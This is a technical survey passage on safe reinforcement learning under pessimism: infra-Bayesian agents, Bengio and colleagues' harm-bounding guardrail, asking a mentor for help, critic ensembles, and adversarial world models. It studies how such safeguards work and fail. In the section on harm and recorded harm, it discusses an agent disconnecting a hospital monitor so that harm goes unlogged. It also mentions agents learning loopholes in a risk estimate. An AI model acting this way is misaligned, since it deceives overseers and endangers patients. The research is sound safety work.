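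In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems without states. In one experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two options. It knew only that the first succeeds 30% to 70% of the time and the second 40% to 80%, and that these rates might change at every step. It always chose the second, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 40%. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of rates, and some chose the first option. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

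Another experiment had two options with success rates of 30% and 70%. In "risky" worlds, the better option sometimes incurred a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent whose prior matched the 99% figure. A Bayesian agent that assigned a 1% probability to being in a risky world had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of 610.

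In mostly safe worlds, the ranking reversed. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times. A Bayesian agent with the right prior had a median regret of 0.4 and a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

The experiment does not test the main claim for infra-Bayesianism, that it can handle non-realizability. The badly informed Bayesian gave risky worlds a 1% prior, so the true world was among its hypotheses, and it failed because it averaged over them. Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.999 would have kept a risky world in the top set and also avoided the trap. A test of non-realizability would need a world that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes but that belongs to one of the infra-Bayesian's sets. Those sets can also be wrong. For example, if the second option's success rate in the earlier experiment could really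 fall to 10%, the guarantee of 0.4 would be false.

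## Harms that are absent from the data, and the price of guarding against them

Suppose a learner's model class contains the true world model, and it is considering an action that nobody has tried. The demonstrated action, a, is worth 0.6 in every plausible world model. The untried action, b, is worth 0.9 in a model with 90% of the posterior, 0.7 in a model with 8%, and 0 in a model with 2%, where it ends in disaster.

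A second learner has trained five critic networks on the same log. The log has no examples of b, so the critics extrapolate from similar actions and estimate b's value at 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. A third learner only counts how often each action appears in the log.

| Rule | Estimate for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.866 | b |
| Worst case at β = 0.95 | 0.7 | b |
| Worst case at β = 0.99 | 0 | a |
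| Five critics with λ = 2 | 0.776 | b |
| Count threshold | no observations | a |

The first two models hold 98% of the posterior, which is enough to fill the top set at β = 0.95. At β = 0.99, the set must also include the disaster model, so the pessimist sticks with action a.

The critics' estimates are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.037. Their mean is 23 standard deviations above zero, and the learner would keep a only if λ were above about 6.8. Adding more critics would probably not change this, because each one is trained to match the rewards in the log. The log contains no disaster, so nothing in the training pushes any critic towards predicting one. The critics' random starting weights make their estimates of b vary between good and very good.

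A rich class of world models includes one in which b leads to disaster, because it contains a "same until E" version of every model that fits the log, and E can be the first use of b. But the pessimist avoids b only if that disaster model has enough posterior weight. When the model holds 2% of the posterior, the pessimist still takes b at β = 0.95, as the learner with critics does. If it held only 0.02%, the pessimist would take b even at β = 0.999.

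The count rule is cruder. It keeps a because the log contains too few uses of b, and it would do so even if all three models rated b highly. Once the log contains enough uses of b, the rule no longer protects the learner. Suppose b causes a disaster once in a thousand uses and the threshold is 50. The first 50 uses have a 95% chance of including no disaster, and the learner may then adopt b as a habit. Cohen and Hutter add that in an environment that changes over time, a mentor's past use of an action does not show that the action is still safe.

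The pessimist can accept the risk of a rare disaster too, because it values b by its average outcome within each model. If b earns 0.9 a step, with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of a disaster that ends all reward, its value with γ = 0.99 is still about 0.82. The precedent theorem offers little help once the mentor has used b without mishap, because it covers events that happen or fail to happen as soon as the learner acts, and this disaster depends on chance afterwards.

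### A disaster for every novelty

If a rich class of models includes one in which opening a certain valve causes a disaster, it also includes one in which writing with a blue pen does. A log that contains neither act cannot rule out either model. A prior that favours short programs does not distinguish them either, because a harmless act can have as short a description as a harmful one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small ε > 0, they construct a prior under which AIXI provably follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

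The construction mixes an ordinary prior with one extra environment, which behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent departs from π and then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call that zero-reward outcome hell and the prior dogmatic. They give the extra environment a share of 1/(1 + ε), and, as with the "same until E" models, no observation can lower its share of the posterior while the agent follows π. With ε = 0.05 the share is about 95%, so no departure can be worth more than 0.048, and the agent stays with any π worth more than 0.05.

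AIXI averages over environments rather than assuming the worst, so only a very lopsided prior can trap it. If its current policy is worth 0.6 and every alternative looks perfect except in the hell environment, an averaging agent will keep to that policy only if the hell environment has at least 40% of the posterior. A pessimist with β = 0.99 takes the minimum, so anything over 1% is enough.

A pessimist with β = 0.99 need not give in to every imaginable objection, because posterior weights add up to 1 and so fewer than 100 models can hold more than 1% each. But the same arithmetic limits its protection, and raising β to cover longer descriptions of harm also admits longer descriptions of harmless things.

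Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy for a bad prior, but that would have the agent try b, which a cautious agent must not do. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor who can try b instead. If the mentor takes b and the next reward is above zero, the disaster model is ruled out. The other two models then have about 92% and 8% of the posterior weight, provided both predicted the reward equally well. The worst case for b becomes 0.7, and the pessimist will take b on its own.

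The rule for asking can bring this about. Suppose the agent models the mentor as taking b. With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time if it draws the first world model and 5% of the time if it draws the second, or about 14% overall. But if every plausible mentor would take a, the mentor's value never exceeds the pessimistic value of 0.6, so the agent never asks and b stays ruled out however good it is.

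Each demonstration rules out only the models it contradicts. A mentor who safely uses a blue pen refutes "disaster at the first use of a blue pen" but not "disaster at the first use of a green pen". The model "disaster at the second use of a blue pen" also remains, though with less weight. Twenty unrelated novelties may need twenty demonstrations, and the mentor has to be willing to perform each one.

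A mentor who occasionally does something better than usual can be more useful than one who is merely consistent. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which a learner eventually earns the best possible reward, even though its mentor is not optimal. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

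### A bound on the probability of harm

Another way to limit over-caution is to be pessimistic only about harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail, a separate check that can veto an agent's proposed actions. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, and each theory about the world gives a probability of harm for each proposed action. The guardrail rejects an action if a cautious estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold C. Designers can refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster by setting C below 0.001, however large the action's expected reward.

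Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger if the right member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of the danger cannot be lower than the right member's, but it may come from a member who is barely credible.

Their solution is to take the highest estimate among credible theories only. They select these with the α rule from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation learner, in which a smaller α keeps more theories. Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior weight. If

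α < δP(i*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set. The reason is the same as for the imitation learner: with that probability, the truth never drops out of the set.

In the three-model example, suppose the chance that b causes harm is 0.1%, 1% and 100% under the three models, and let C be 10%. The posterior-weighted average is about 2.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow b. With α = 0.05, the credible set excludes the third model, so the highest estimate is 1% and the guardrail still allows b. With α = 0.01, the set includes the third model and the guardrail rejects b.

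The theorem requires a much smaller α than either of these if the true theory has a low prior weight. For P(i*) = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. The set is always finite, but at that α it can contain about 4,600 theories when the leading theory holds a tenth of the posterior. One simple theory among them that wrongly predicts harm is enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no credible set. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δP(i*). This bound is easier to approximate but much weaker. With the same P(i*) and δ, the leading model's 90% weight and 0.1% estimate make the bound at least 0.0009/0.0005 = 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

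#### Independent and dependent data

These results hold even when each observation depends on all the earlier ones, as happens when a learner changes its behaviour as it learns.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works in the long run. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the guardrail's estimate cannot be too low. The theorem guarantees that this point will come but not when, and an observer cannot tell whether it has been reached.

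The rule for independent data also assumes that no two theories give the observations the same probabilities. This assumption fails when a harm is absent from the data. If the process that generates the log never produces b, a theory in which b is safe and one in which b is a disaster can give every record the same probability, so more records will never distinguish them. Because the theorem for dependent data allows such pairs, it is the relevant one for unprecedented harm.

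That theorem holds for every step and every proposed action at once, so the guarantee would still hold if an agent searched thousands of proposals for one that the guardrail will pass. By contrast, a learner that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The guarantee depends on an exact posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists as an open question how to stop an agent from learning the loopholes in a risk estimate.

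A fixed threshold C also does not account for the risk of doing nothing, which can be greater than the risk of acting when a patient is in septic shock. The later *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares the predicted harm of acting with that of abstaining.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested four guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each arm had ten features, present or absent at random, and a hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of one.

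If a reward exceeded a fixed level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The level was roughly the expected mean reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues meant this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

The agent knew each arm's features and started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. It chose arms at random, favouring those with a higher expected reward. Of the four guardrails, one used the α rule, one used the rule for independent data, and one used the posterior average. The fourth used the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would not know. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

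With α close to 1, the guardrail based on the α rule rejected few actions and the agent died often. Having more actions available raised the agent's reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and both deaths and reward were low. The guardrail for independent data was similarly strict, although its assumptions did not hold here.

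At intermediate values of α, the α rule performed much like the posterior average. Sometimes it gave lower reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse. So this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst credible theory to the average, except for someone willing to give up nearly all the reward.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk below 5% over an episode would require a C of about 0.002, and an agent that runs for longer would need an even lower threshold.

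Bengio and colleagues ran a separate test, in which the agent chose arms evenly and no episode ended early, to check how often the α rule's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is uninformative once α exceeds about 0.001, but the actual frequency was far higher than the bound at larger values of α.

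That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

The bandit is also a mild test of unprecedented harm. The agent never sees an explosion before the one that ends its episode, but it knows the level that causes one, and it can infer the danger of an untried arm from features it shares with other arms. None of the 1,024 theories has the form "the same until someone pulls arm seven". A harder test would include such theories and measure how many harmless arms they stop the agent from pulling.

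Over-caution is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. Simple theories may classify a harmless action as harmful however large the dataset, and nobody has bounded how much this would hamper an agent. Their suggested remedy is again a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Harm and recorded harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions except about the harm variable. The first sets this variable to 1 when harm has occurred, and the second when somebody or something has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

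The two theories give different estimates of harm for actions that interfere with the recording. Suppose an agent in a hospital proposes to disconnect the monitor that logs dangerous drops in blood pressure. This is safe under the second theory, since no drop will appear in the log, but dangerous under the first. If α is small enough for both theories to be in the credible set, the guardrail uses the higher estimate of harm and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system could avoid the first instance of tampering, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

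When the log misses a harm, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose the theories of real harm and recorded harm start with equal weight, and a patient comes to harm that the log misses. If the theory of real harm gave "no harm in the log" a probability of 1% and the theory of recorded harm gave it 99%, the odds become 99 to 1 against the theory of real harm. A second missed case leaves that theory with about 0.01% of the weight. With α = 0.001, it drops out of the credible set, and the guardrail no longer blocks disconnecting the monitor.

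An accident can have the same effect as an agent's tampering, for example if a sensor fails unnoticed for a week. People who rely on such a guardrail would need to find the missed cases another way and correct the data before the learner updates on it.

### Checking that the class contains the truth

The bound also fails if the true theory is not among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles, because the coin is fair but the learner considers only two coins with equal and opposite biases. Suppose one lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. Each head multiplies the odds for the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads is ordinary, and it puts the odds for the first coin at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. Later the surplus will reverse, and the learner will become just as sure of the second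 coin. If one coin stood for a dangerous world and the other for a safe one, the guardrail would alternate between forbidding an action and allowing it.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is an unsigned 2026 draft that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected under a rule against text written with language models, so it has no authority beyond its argument. The draft accepts the mathematics but objects that nobody can independently check realizability, the assumption that the class contains an adequate theory of the world. It argues that checking this would require knowing what an adequate theory looks like, which is most of the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The draft also points out that the proofs require a countable set of theories.

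The charge of circularity is too strong. Someone can have good reason to think that a class contains the truth without knowing which member is true. Cohen and Hutter use the class of all environments that a program can simulate or approximate, and they regard realizability there as innocuous. This class is countable because programs are countable, so the second complaint matters little in principle.

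A class that large may make the guardrail too cautious to use. If the shortest program for the true environment takes 1,000 bits, a prior that halves for each bit gives it a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires an α below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and the credible set may hold so many theories that almost any action is harmful according to some of them. Earlier data can raise the true environment's weight, which allows a larger α. But a designer who narrows the class to make the guardrail usable has to argue that it still contains the true environment, and the draft's objection then applies in full.

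### Asking for help when a state is unfamiliar

A learner can also decide when to ask for help without using a posterior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true world model, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. A finite list of possible environments meets both conditions, but they think such a list is unrealistic for many problems. Their learner asks whenever its situation differs too much from those in which it has seen the mentor act.

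Plaut and colleagues want the learner's total shortfall against the mentor to go to zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. An average shortfall that goes to zero is not enough, because the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. A learner that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

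The 2024 paper proves that, without further assumptions about the mentor, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The positive results in that paper and in the later *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore rely on several conditions.

The central condition is local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π^m(s) the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two states,

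|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The loss from copying what the mentor did in a similar state is at most L times the distance between the two states. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state in its memory.

The learner must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. One measure of this is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for some ordinary classes, such as rules of the form "give the drug when blood pressure is below some level", where an adversary can keep choosing pressures close to the unknown level. The VC dimension of that class, the largest number of states on which it allows every pattern of yes and no, is only 1. A finite VC dimension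 is enough if states arrive with enough randomness that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution.

The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues uses an ordinary learner to predict what the mentor would do. The learner improves by asking the mentor questions at random times. Before acting on a prediction, the algorithm looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the same action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the algorithm asks the mentor and stores the answer; otherwise it takes the predicted action.

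In the example with a and b, the algorithm has no stored state in which the mentor took b, so it asks the mentor if it predicts b. If the mentor then takes b, the algorithm can take b itself in nearby states. The count rule also excludes b, but it cannot learn more from a fixed log.

Mistakes remain possible, but each is cheap. If the algorithm acts wrongly, it has still taken an action that the mentor chose within distance ε, so by local generalization it loses at most Lε. The total loss is at most this amount times the number of wrong predictions. With n dimensions and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the number of wrong predictions grows more slowly than ε shrinks, and the total loss against the mentor is of order

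L·T^(−1/(2n+2))·(d log T + 1/σ),

where d is the VC dimension. The number of questions is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where D is the greatest distance between any two states that the learner meets. The last term arises because the learner may have to ask once in every small region of the space, and the number of regions multiplies with each dimension.

Over T steps, straying from the mentor's course can reduce reward by at most T. Plaut and colleagues show that the total reward lost is at most about T times the loss in the catastrophe problem, so multiplying the loss above by T gives their regret bound.

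For a million steps, the power of T in the bound on questions is about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten, before the other factors. If the greatest distance between states is 2, Dⁿ is 1,024 in ten dimensions, and the bound does not fall below one question per step until T reaches about 10⁶⁶. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial dataset to help, since the mentor would then not have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

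Like the precedent theorem, this result does not require a definition of catastrophe. The algorithm never observes rewards or probabilities of harm, so one run satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe that fits local generalization. Without rewards, however, the learner cannot discover that b is better than a. Its target is the mentor's performance, while Cohen and Hutter's agent can use reward to exceed it.

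Local generalization also rules out some disasters by assumption. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a learner can treat them alike. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail when the description records only size. They answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart. But someone has to choose a distance measure that does this before the jump has appeared in any data, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior that puts enough weight on the disaster.

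Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several ways for a trained agent to decide when to ask for help. They used CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Asking for help consistently improved performance. However, with the methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin, so a distance computed from it could not detect a change in the coin.

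## What is lost when neural networks approximate the posterior or the bound

The precedent theorem needs the agent's top set to contain μ_E, the world model in which the event E ends all reward. The theorem for pessimistic value iteration needs the penalty Γ to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. Practical systems replace the top set with a few trained networks, or Γ with a multiple of the disagreement among critics. With either replacement, the condition the theorem needs can fail, and its proof then no longer applies.

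Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations of their agent will keep its properties "in practice, or perhaps even in theory". *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) offers a faster version of the Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting functions to data. Its running time grows roughly as n log n for n data points, instead of n³. For 100,000 points, ignoring constants, that is about two million operations instead of 10¹⁵. This helps a learner that is uncertain about a function of a fixed list of inputs, but the pessimistic agent is uncertain about whole environments.

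### A few samples from the posterior

Suppose a computer could draw world models at random from the exact posterior. The chance that n draws all miss a model of posterior weight w is (1 − w)ⁿ. When w is small, a 95% chance of including the model takes about 3/w draws. For a weight of 10⁻⁴, that is about 30,000 draws. Five draws would include the model about 0.05% of the time.

The theorem can require far more than this. In the earlier numerical example, the top set had to hold all but 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the posterior, and finding a model at the edge of that set would take about six million draws. An agent that draws new samples before each decision also has to find the model every time. To include a model of weight 10⁻⁴ at all of 1,000 decisions with 95% probability, it needs about 99,000 draws per decision.

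Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has the same weakness. If the true theory's posterior weight fell to 0.0005, the lowest value their theorem allows in the earlier example, five draws would include it about 0.25% of the time.

The posterior average is much easier to approximate than the minimum over models. If values lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over n draws is at most 0.5/√n, however many models the class contains. Leaving out a model of weight 10⁻⁴ changes the average by about 10⁻⁴ at most, but it can raise the minimum from 0 to 0.9.

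The untried action b from the previous section is worth 0.9, 0.7 or 0 under models with 90%, 8% and 2% of the posterior. Five draws from the posterior give an estimate of its average value, 0.866, with a standard error of 0.06. But 90% of the time, none of the five is the model in which b is worth 0, and the learner then puts the worst case at 0.7 or higher. The learner needs 149 draws to have a 95% chance of including that model.

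Sampling also makes it partly random which models near the cutoff enter the top set. A sample of 30,000 includes any particular model of weight 10⁻⁵ about a quarter of the time, and there may be thousands of such models. The learner could refuse an action at one step and accept it at the next only because the sample changed.

### Ensembles as stand-ins for posterior samples

Since exact sampling from the posterior is rarely possible, designers usually rely on ensembles. Alignment researchers disagree about whether an ensemble of five networks does what five posterior samples would. In one online debate, a sceptic of Bayesian methods argued that if the prior is whatever neural networks tend to learn, posterior samples will contain the same spurious patterns as trained networks, and that if another prior would be better, designers could train ordinary networks towards it. The sceptic also asked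 how a learner that is cautious about a million models would ever do anything.

The defender agreed that, with the same prior, an exact Bayesian learner would behave much like a very large ensemble. But the defender said that small ensembles do not seem to help much in practice, and that a Bayesian method might represent the posterior with far less computation. A million different models can also share the features that matter. For example, someone may give each possible floor plan of an unknown building less than a one-in-a-million chance and still be nearly certain that the building has a door.

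The sceptic is right about the number five, since even five exact samples from the posterior would almost always miss a model like μ_E. But an exact posterior gives μ_E a definite weight, and training does not guarantee this. No data from before E distinguish μ_E from μ, so how often training ends at each depends on the network's initial parameters and design. The reply about the building is also less helpful for unprecedented harm, because for every novelty a rich class contains a model that predicts disaster and disagrees with the rest.

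Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that when very wide networks all train on the same log, their disagreement depends on the spread of their starting weights and on which states and actions the log contains, but not on the rewards. Two logs with the same states and actions would therefore produce the same disagreement, even if the rewards were perfectly consistent in one and mostly noise in the other. A valid penalty would have to be larger for the noisy log.

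They also found that ensembles were not enough on their own when the log was narrow, for example when it contained only expert behaviour. Without bad actions to learn from, the critics could not predict well which actions were bad, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a term that directly lowers the value of actions outside the log. A learner with a good demonstrator is likely to have this kind of log.

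Recent work has not removed the problem. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes penalties based on ensembles of world models as heuristics without formal guarantees. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test critics more directly. Their system samples many possible actions and scores each by its LCB value plus a measure of support, an estimate of how likely the policy behind the log was to take that action.

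When Wang and colleagues removed the support term, disagreement among the critics was the only protection left in the score. The share of decisions with unusually low support, more than two standard deviations below the average candidate's, rose from 0.7% to 21.7%. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, no average score changed by more than two points. On three simple mazes, the scores fell from 154, 104 and 69 to 0, 6 and 0. In one harder maze the score rose from 6 to 74, so avoiding unusual actions had lowered the score there. Wang and colleagues kept λ fixed, and a larger λ might have prevented some of the losses. At the settings they chose, though, disagreement did not reliably show when the learner was far from its data.

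### Training an adversary to find the bad model

A search can find a model that random draws would miss. It can start from the model that best fits the log and change it step by step to make the agent's plan look worse, while keeping the fit good enough.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes training a reinforcement learner's policy inside a world model built by an adversary. While the agent acts, the adversary trains this model on the observations and rewards. It makes the agent's rewards in the model as low as it can while keeping the model's loss not much higher than the best model's.

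The limit on loss plays the same role as β. Suppose the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole log plus a complexity penalty that acts as a prior. A model whose loss is α higher than the best model's then has e^(−α) times the best model's posterior weight, so an allowance of 9.2 admits models with as little as a ten-thousandth of that weight. μ_E fits the log as well as μ, so its loss is higher only because it is more complex. Admitting μ_E requires an allowance 6.9 larger than admitting μ does if μ_E has a thousandth of μ's prior weight, and about 69 larger if E takes 100 bits to describe.

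The proposal's main example is lying. If lies are always punished in the training data, the adversary may choose a model in which every lie is punished, including lies too subtle for people to detect. The agent can try such lies inside the model and learn to avoid them. The argument is not supported by an experiment or by a theorem about the trained system. It works only if the adversary finds that model and the agent tries enough lies in it.

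If the adversary's search misses the worst model allowed, the agent computes its pessimistic value from a less bad model. The value is then too high, which is the dangerous direction of error.

#### RAMBO and its adversarial weight

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turned a similar idea into a working algorithm. It starts from the worst-case problem behind Uehara and Sun's CPPO, and measures how close a model is to the best-fitting one using only logged states and actions. A policy that solved this problem exactly would keep CPPO's guarantee, and with high probability its worst-case value would be a lower bound on its true value.

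RAMBO solves an easier problem. It trains the world model to minimise

(weight × value of the policy) − log-likelihood of the log,

and keeps the weight fixed. A proper treatment of the limit would keep adjusting the weight until the model satisfied it. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each log, two with a weight of 0.0003 and one with a weight of zero, and reported the one whose policy did best in the simulator. On some logs zero won, which means that the best version had no adversary.

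The adversary seemed useful overall. The total score across twelve robot tasks was 826 with it and 694 without it, although picking the best of three settings inflates the first figure. Choosing the setting from the training values alone, as someone without a simulator would have to, gave a total of 786.

In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran RAMBO with five weights on a log of a running robot. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave similar value estimates. At 0.05 the estimates fell sharply and did not settle, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded. On this log, RAMBO went from almost no added pessimism to collapse, with no usable range in between.

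Their replacement, ROMI, looks at states near each recorded next state and trains the world model to predict one with a value close to the lowest among them. The degree of caution is easier to control because it is set by the size of the neighbourhood. But a disaster unlike anything in the log will not be in any of these neighbourhoods, and away from the log ROMI relies on the network to generalise. Qiao and colleagues prove that the estimated value exceeds the true value by at most γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error the network makes when it generalises. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the estimate could be up to 9.9 too high.

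#### ARMOR and the comparison with a reference policy

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, have the adversary attack the learner's improvement over a reference policy, which need not be the policy that produced the log. Their method, ARMOR, looks for

argmax_π min_M [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)],

where J_M(π) is the value of policy π in model M, and M ranges over models whose loss is within α of the best.

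If the true environment is among the allowed models, the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy is at least as good as the reference. The reference improves on itself by zero in every model, so the largest worst-case improvement is at least zero. The chosen policy's true improvement is at least its worst-case improvement, so it is also at least zero.

In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The log contains only moves to the left, which lead to a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy always goes right, where the reward is 1. The log has no data on the right-hand side, but in at least one allowed model the reference policy earns a reward there. The learner can avoid doing worse than the reference policy in that model only by going right too.

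ARMOR's guarantee holds if the adversary finds a model, not necessarily the worst one, in which the new policy (1) performs no better relative to the reference than it does in the true environment and (2) still performs at least as well as the reference. Nobody can check the first condition without knowing the true environment.

The implementation replaces the limit α with fixed weights and alternates between updating the adversary and updating the policy. The adversary learns a thousand times faster than the policy, which helps it keep up. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 14 logs with a nearly expert reference policy. They judged the result clearly better than the reference on five logs and no worse on all 14, though they counted overlapping confidence intervals as "no worse", which is a lenient test. They say the guarantee would fail if the adversary were far from solving its part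 of the problem.

| Method | Intended limit on the adversary | What training uses | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's proposal | loss close to the best model's | not specified | nothing about the trained version |
| RAMBO | closeness to the best-fitting model on the log | a fixed weight of 0.0003 or 0 | the exact solution |
| ROMI | distance from recorded next states | random samples of nearby states | value error, given the network's generalisation error |
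| ARMOR | loss close to the best model's | fixed weights | the exact solution |

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* treats the conflict as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, anticipating the other's reply. Its target is a local equilibrium, so even a successful search covers only replies close to the current one.

### What λ means after tuning

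For normally distributed errors, a 95% lower confidence bound lies 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate. The λ in an LCB critic would be the same kind of number if σ measured the critics' real error, but in practice designers try several values and keep the one that yields the most reward. The values that three systems used are listed below, with the error rates they would imply if the errors were normal and σ were correct.

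| System | λ | Implied chance of an overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 0.5 | 31% |
| GEM, robot locomotion and simple mazes | 1 | 16% |
| GEM, mazes with a four-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues' MSG | 4 or 8 | 0.003% or less |

Probably no one wanted an error rate of 16% for one robot and 0.02% for another. Reward scale does not explain the difference either, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the mean and σ by ten. The tuned λ compensates for the mismatch between σ and the real error in each system, and reflects how much caution helps in each task.

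Tuning λ for reward is a particularly poor way to prepare for rare harms. If no disaster occurs in the test runs, the designer has no reason to choose a λ large enough to prevent one. SPAR's scores fell when λ went from 0.5 to 2, so a designer who looked only at reward would reject the more cautious setting.

### Critics that share their errors

A critic learns by matching its estimate to a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. In an ensemble, each critic can use its own estimate of that next value, or all of them can share one target that already includes the penalty. Sharing was more common when Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote, and they showed that a shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus.

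With separate targets, errors pass backwards through each critic and the designer measures the spread between critics at the end, whereas with a shared target the algorithm measures the spread first and then passes it backwards. Some coefficients in this backward step can be negative, because raising a network's output for one input may lower it for another.

Suppose the estimate for one action depends on errors at two places, with coefficients 1 and −0.5, and the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3. With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting it raises the estimate. If each critic has its own targets instead and the errors are uncorrelated, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.8. Separate targets cannot produce a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative.

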